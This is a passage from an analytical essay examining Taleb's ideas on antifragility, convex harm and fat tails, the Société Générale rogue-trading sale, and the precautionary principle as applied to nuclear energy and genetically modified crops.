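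The harshest critics, Tatyana Kovalenko and Didier Sornette of ETH Zurich, conclude in *Dynamical Diagnosis and Solutions for Resilient Natural and Social Systems* (2012) that antifragility does not exist, because anything that gains from one kind of shock remains vulnerable to others. Their main example is the put option, a contract that pays out when the price of an asset falls. Its owner gains from a crash only if the seller can pay.

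They give two cases. In the 1980s, many large investors imitated put options by selling shares automatically as prices fell, and in October 1987 their combined selling made the crash worse. Before the 2008 crisis, banks bought protection against mortgage losses from the insurer AIG, which then needed a government rescue to pay what it owed. The second case is stronger because AIG's customers had contracts that should have paid out, while the investors of 1987 didn't own real options.

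Taleb does not appear to have answered Kovalenko and Sornette directly, but parts of his technical work already allow for their objection. Taleb and Douady count an insured house as robust only if we ignore the risk that the insurer fails. Taleb and West later wrote that antifragility holds only over a limited range and for a single random variable. With that restriction, a put option can be antifragile to falling prices and fragile to the failure of its seller. Kovalenko and Sornette are therefore right that it makes little sense to call a whole strategy antifragile without naming the shock, but their examples do not contradict the formal definition of fragility.

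## What does the idea support in reasoning about extreme risks?

Comparing one large fall with many small ones doesn't show how often large falls happen. To estimate the expected harm from a risk, we need to know how often shocks of each size occur and how much harm each does. Taleb worries most about risks that combine convex harm with large shocks that are rare, but not rare enough to ignore.

Suppose shocks come in three sizes, each ten times larger and a hundred times rarer than the one before. The table shows the total harm from each size over 10,000 years.

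| Size of shock | Number of shocks | Linear harm | Squared harm | Cubed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

If shocks of size 10 are a hundredth as frequent as shocks of size 1, their total harm depends on how harm grows with size. They do a tenth as much harm in total if harm is proportional to size, the same amount if it grows with the square of size, and ten times as much if it grows with the cube.

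Shocks like these have a fat tail, meaning extreme events are common enough for one to dominate the total. In their 2014 paper on the precautionary principle, Taleb and colleagues contrast body weight, which has a thin tail, with wealth, which has a fat one. Nobody weighs as much as ten average adults, but one person can be richer than the poorest two billion people combined.

When the tail is thin enough, convexity makes little difference. In a normal distribution, a shock of more than ten standard deviations is about 2 × 10²² times rarer than a shock of more than one. If harm grows with the cube of a shock's size, a shock ten times as large does a thousand times as much harm, which is far too little to offset its rarity.

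If the distribution of shocks has a fat tail, convexity gives the distribution of harm an even fatter one. If the chance of a shock larger than x falls in proportion to x^(−α), and harm is x^p, then the chance of harm greater than y falls in proportion to y^(−α/p). In the table α is 2, so if harm is the cube of the shock, α/p is 2/3. The average harm is finite only if α/p is above 1. Real harm has a ceiling, which makes its average finite, but any estimate of that average depends heavily on where the ceiling is.

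Past data can therefore greatly understate expected harm. In the example, a 30-year record has about a 74 percent chance of containing no shock larger than size 1. The average harm in such a record would be 1 unit a year. If harm is cubed, the true average is 111 units a year, so such a record misses 99 percent of the expected harm.

Taleb and colleagues cite the financial crisis of 2008, which followed a long calm that economists called the "great moderation". People who relied on data from those years misjudged the risk of a crash. However, a safe system also produces calm data, so a quiet record is not evidence of hidden danger.

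### Splitting up a €49 billion sale

Taleb's practical advice is to break up anything that could cause a large shock. His main financial example is Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale who secretly bet on rising share prices. According to *Mission Green* (2008), the report of the bank's internal investigation, Kerviel built up a €49 billion position in stock-index futures (contracts whose value follows a share index) between January 2 and 18, 2008. The bank discovered the position on January 20 and closed it over the next three days, losing €6.4 billion. The better-known figure of €4.9 billion is that loss minus the €1.5 billion Kerviel had made in 2007.

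In the draft chapter, Taleb describes a forced sale of close to $70 billion and blames its size for a loss of nearly $6 billion. He claims that a sale a tenth as large would have cost nothing, because the market would have absorbed it without panic. By his reasoning, ten smaller banks, each with a rogue trader like Jérôme Kerviel operating on a smaller scale, would have lost almost nothing in total.

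Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, estimate that the sale itself cost €2.7 to €3.3 billion, roughly half of the bank's loss. They attribute the rest to falls in share prices before the sale began. In their model, the price drops roughly in proportion to the amount sold, so the cost of a sale grows with about the square of its size. A sale a tenth as large would cost about a hundredth as much, so ten of them together would cost about a tenth as much, or around €300 million. This supports Taleb's point that one large shock does more harm than many small ones, though €300 million is more than "almost nothing".

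Some studies of ordinary trades find instead that the price drop grows with the square root of the amount sold. The cost would then grow with the amount to the power 1.5, which is still convex, and splitting one large sale into ten equal sales would cut the total cost to about a third. But the square-root model predicts a drop of only 0.7 percent for this sale. European share prices fell 9.4 percent between Friday's close and Monday's low, much closer to the 10.8 percent that Kyle and Obizhaeva's model predicts.

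Société Générale didn't think its selling was to blame. In its *Explanatory note about the exceptional fraud* (2008), the bank pointed to a sharp fall in Asian markets before it began to sell, and reported keeping its sales to about 8 percent of trading in each futures market. Kyle and Obizhaeva object that related markets behave like a single large one, and that the whole position equaled 28 percent of a normal day's trading in European shares and futures. Their explanation is plausible, but the model's predictions are rough. It predicts a 46 percent fall for the crash of 1929, when prices fell 25 percent, and a 0.6 percent fall for the "flash crash" of May 2010, when they fell 5 percent.

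### When splitting works

Taleb's comparison requires the ten traders to act independently and at random times. If all ten banks had discovered their frauds on the same weekend, the market would have faced the same €49 billion of sales on Monday, and each bank's selling would have lowered the price that the others received. Accordingly, when many people sell for the same reason, Kyle and Obizhaeva treat their sales as one large bet. In October 1987, separate institutions that sold automatically did so together, and prices fell by 32 percent.

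Spreading sales over time can help even when the sellers share a motive. After the crash of 1929, bankers and the New York Fed provided credit that let brokers sell off their customers' shares over about five weeks. Kyle and Obizhaeva think this is one reason prices fell less than their model predicts. Taleb makes a similar point about a crowded theater, where a thousand people trying to leave within a minute are in far more danger than a thousand leaving over half an hour.

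Independence also matters for the half of Société Générale's loss that came before the sale. Ten traders who each held a tenth of Kerviel's position in January 2008 would together have lost just as much when prices fell. Gains by some traders would have offset losses by others only if they had bet at different times or in different directions.

In *Risk externalities and too big to fail*, Taleb and Tapiero (2010) use rogue trading to argue for limits on firm size. They assume that a firm can lose no more than its capital, but that the losses it causes others have no limit. They consider a firm too big if the expected losses to others grow at an increasing rate as it puts more capital at risk.

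Taleb and colleagues extend the advice to pollution, recommending small amounts of many pollutants over a large amount of one. If harm is convex and the pollutants are unrelated, this does less harm in total, as with small falls. Diversifying also limits the damage if a pollutant that seemed safe in small doses turns out to be very harmful in large ones. But Taleb and colleagues say we have to reduce the total when the sources are related. For example, dividing carbon dioxide emissions among ten power stations doesn't reduce the harm, because all the gas enters the same atmosphere.

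In the letter to Brand, Taleb suggests that cutting carbon emissions by 20 percent might reduce the harm by more than half, and that raising them by 10 percent might double the risk. If harm is emissions raised to a power, the first figure requires a power above 3.1, and the second a power of about 7.3. Both claims are much stronger than convexity alone, and the letter contains no evidence for them.

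### Local harm and ruin

The precautionary-principle paper uses the example of a ten-meter fall again to explain why small-scale pollution does not call for extreme caution. It reserves that caution for ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery, such as human extinction. If an action might cause ruin on a global scale, its proponents must show with near-certainty that it is safe. For risks that stay local, society can use ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Taleb and colleagues therefore do not apply the near-certainty requirement to vaccination, or to crossing the road, since one pedestrian's death does not cause everyone else's.

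They measure harm by adding up destruction over the whole time it lasts. Ruin lasts forever, so they count its harm as infinite, and any nonzero chance of it outweighs every finite benefit. They argue that destroying all of humanity is more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth of it, because nobody would be left to have a future. On this view, the harm curve gets steeper toward the end, unlike the curve for one person's fall, which flattens at death.

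Treating ruin as infinitely harmful is a poor basis for decisions, however. It makes a one-in-ten chance of ruin no worse than a one-in-a-trillion chance, and it gives no way to choose when refusing a technology also carries some chance of ruin. The neurologist Steven Novella raises both problems in *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014), a response to an earlier version of the paper. He would accept a one-in-a-trillion chance of destroying the Earth in an experiment that could provide cheap, clean fusion power. He also notes that banning modified crops would mean relying more on other ways of growing food, which may be riskier.

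Taleb and colleagues accept that some risks are practically zero, because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations. But this brings back the question of how small a chance has to be before we can ignore it, which treating the harm as infinite was supposed to make irrelevant. Treating the harm as very large but finite would justify much of the same caution without this problem. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, before counting future generations.

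In "The Precautionary Principle", Taleb and his co-authors reach different verdicts on nuclear energy and genetically modified crops. They accept a cost-benefit analysis for small-scale nuclear energy, because researchers have studied its dangers extensively and it threatens only the surrounding region. At some larger scale, which they leave to further analysis, they would apply the precautionary principle.

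"The Precautionary Principle" calls for severe limits on genetically modified crops at any scale. Such crops can breed with wild plants, and nobody can then recall the modified genes. They also reach almost everyone's food. In 2014, nearly 90 percent of the corn and 94 percent of the soybeans grown in the United States were genetically modified. Growing a single crop over large areas adds to the danger, because one weakness can then affect the entire harvest.

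Taleb and colleagues state that exposure to nuclear energy is nonlinear. They say exposure to modified crops is not, and that these crops pose "systemic risks even in small amounts". The ten-meter fall therefore supports their tolerance of small amounts of nuclear power, but they need a different argument against modified crops.

### Small shocks and small chances

Ten one-meter falls may leave no lasting damage, because the body can recover after each one. But repeating a small risk of ruin makes eventual ruin more likely. Someone who takes a 1-in-10,000 chance of ruin 10,000 times has about a 63 percent chance of being ruined (1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000).

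Splitting a risk into smaller ones doesn't necessarily make ruin less likely. A single 1 percent chance of ruin is almost exactly as dangerous as a hundred separate chances of 0.01 percent. Dividing a dose into ten helps only if each part carries less than a tenth of the full dose's chance of ruin.

Taleb and colleagues conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable. That is right if people keep taking the same independent risk forever. But if the chance starts at 1 in 10,000 and halves each time, the total chance of ruin never exceeds 2 in 10,000. The risks may also share a single cause. If a technology has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing ruin the first time anyone uses it, and is otherwise always safe, using it 10,000 times is no more dangerous than using it once.

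A recent proposal for AI safety aims to reduce risk over time. Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, call a system antifragile if its average regret falls over time, where regret is the gap between its performance and what the best policy would have achieved. They contrast this with Taleb and Douady's definition, which concerns how payoffs vary. A system could therefore be antifragile in Jin and Lee's sense while its harm function remained steeply convex, as long as it kept improving. It would also have to survive long enough to improve, and they recommend stress tests in simulations or at a small scale, where failures are recoverable.

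### Do modified crops add up to a long fall?

Novella accepts that a fall illustrates fragility, but he uses it to argue against the paper's conclusion about modified crops. He writes that a person could probably fall one foot a hundred times without harm, while a single hundred-foot fall might be fatal. He compares each modified crop to a one-foot fall, and thinks such falls will never add up to a hundred-foot one because nature has many ways of restoring its balance. He considers invasive species far riskier than modified crops, but says even they can devastate an ecosystem without making it collapse.

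The comparison works only if the harm from each crop stays small. A fall ends when the person lands, but an escaped plant can reproduce, so even a small escape can become a large one. Suppose each escaped plant leaves an average of 0.9 descendants in the next generation. One escape then leads to about ten plants in total, counting the first, before the line dies out. If the average is 1.1, one escape leads to nearly 14,000 plants in the hundredth generation.

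The dispute is therefore about whether harm from modified crops would spread. The example of the fall can't settle this, because a fall injures only the person who falls. Taleb and colleagues give reasons to expect modified genes to spread, but they don't identify a specific way this would lead to ruin, and even a gene that spread everywhere might do little damage. They argue that scientists can recognize a systemic risk without knowing its details. This argument may justify careful study, but it doesn't show that the harm would be ruinous.

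A clean safety record doesn't rule out a small risk of disaster. If each new crop independently carried a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster, there would still be a 5 percent chance of no disaster after about 30,000 crops. So Taleb and colleagues are right that a few harmless examples prove little. But the same arithmetic applies to new crops from conventional breeding, which they consider safe because harmful varieties die out locally before they can spread.

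That is a claim about biology, yet they deny that judging these risks requires expertise in biology. They write that nobody asks an expert on roulette odds whether he is a carpenter. But the odds at roulette are known, whereas biologists have to find out how often modified genes escape, whether they persist in the wild and what they do there.
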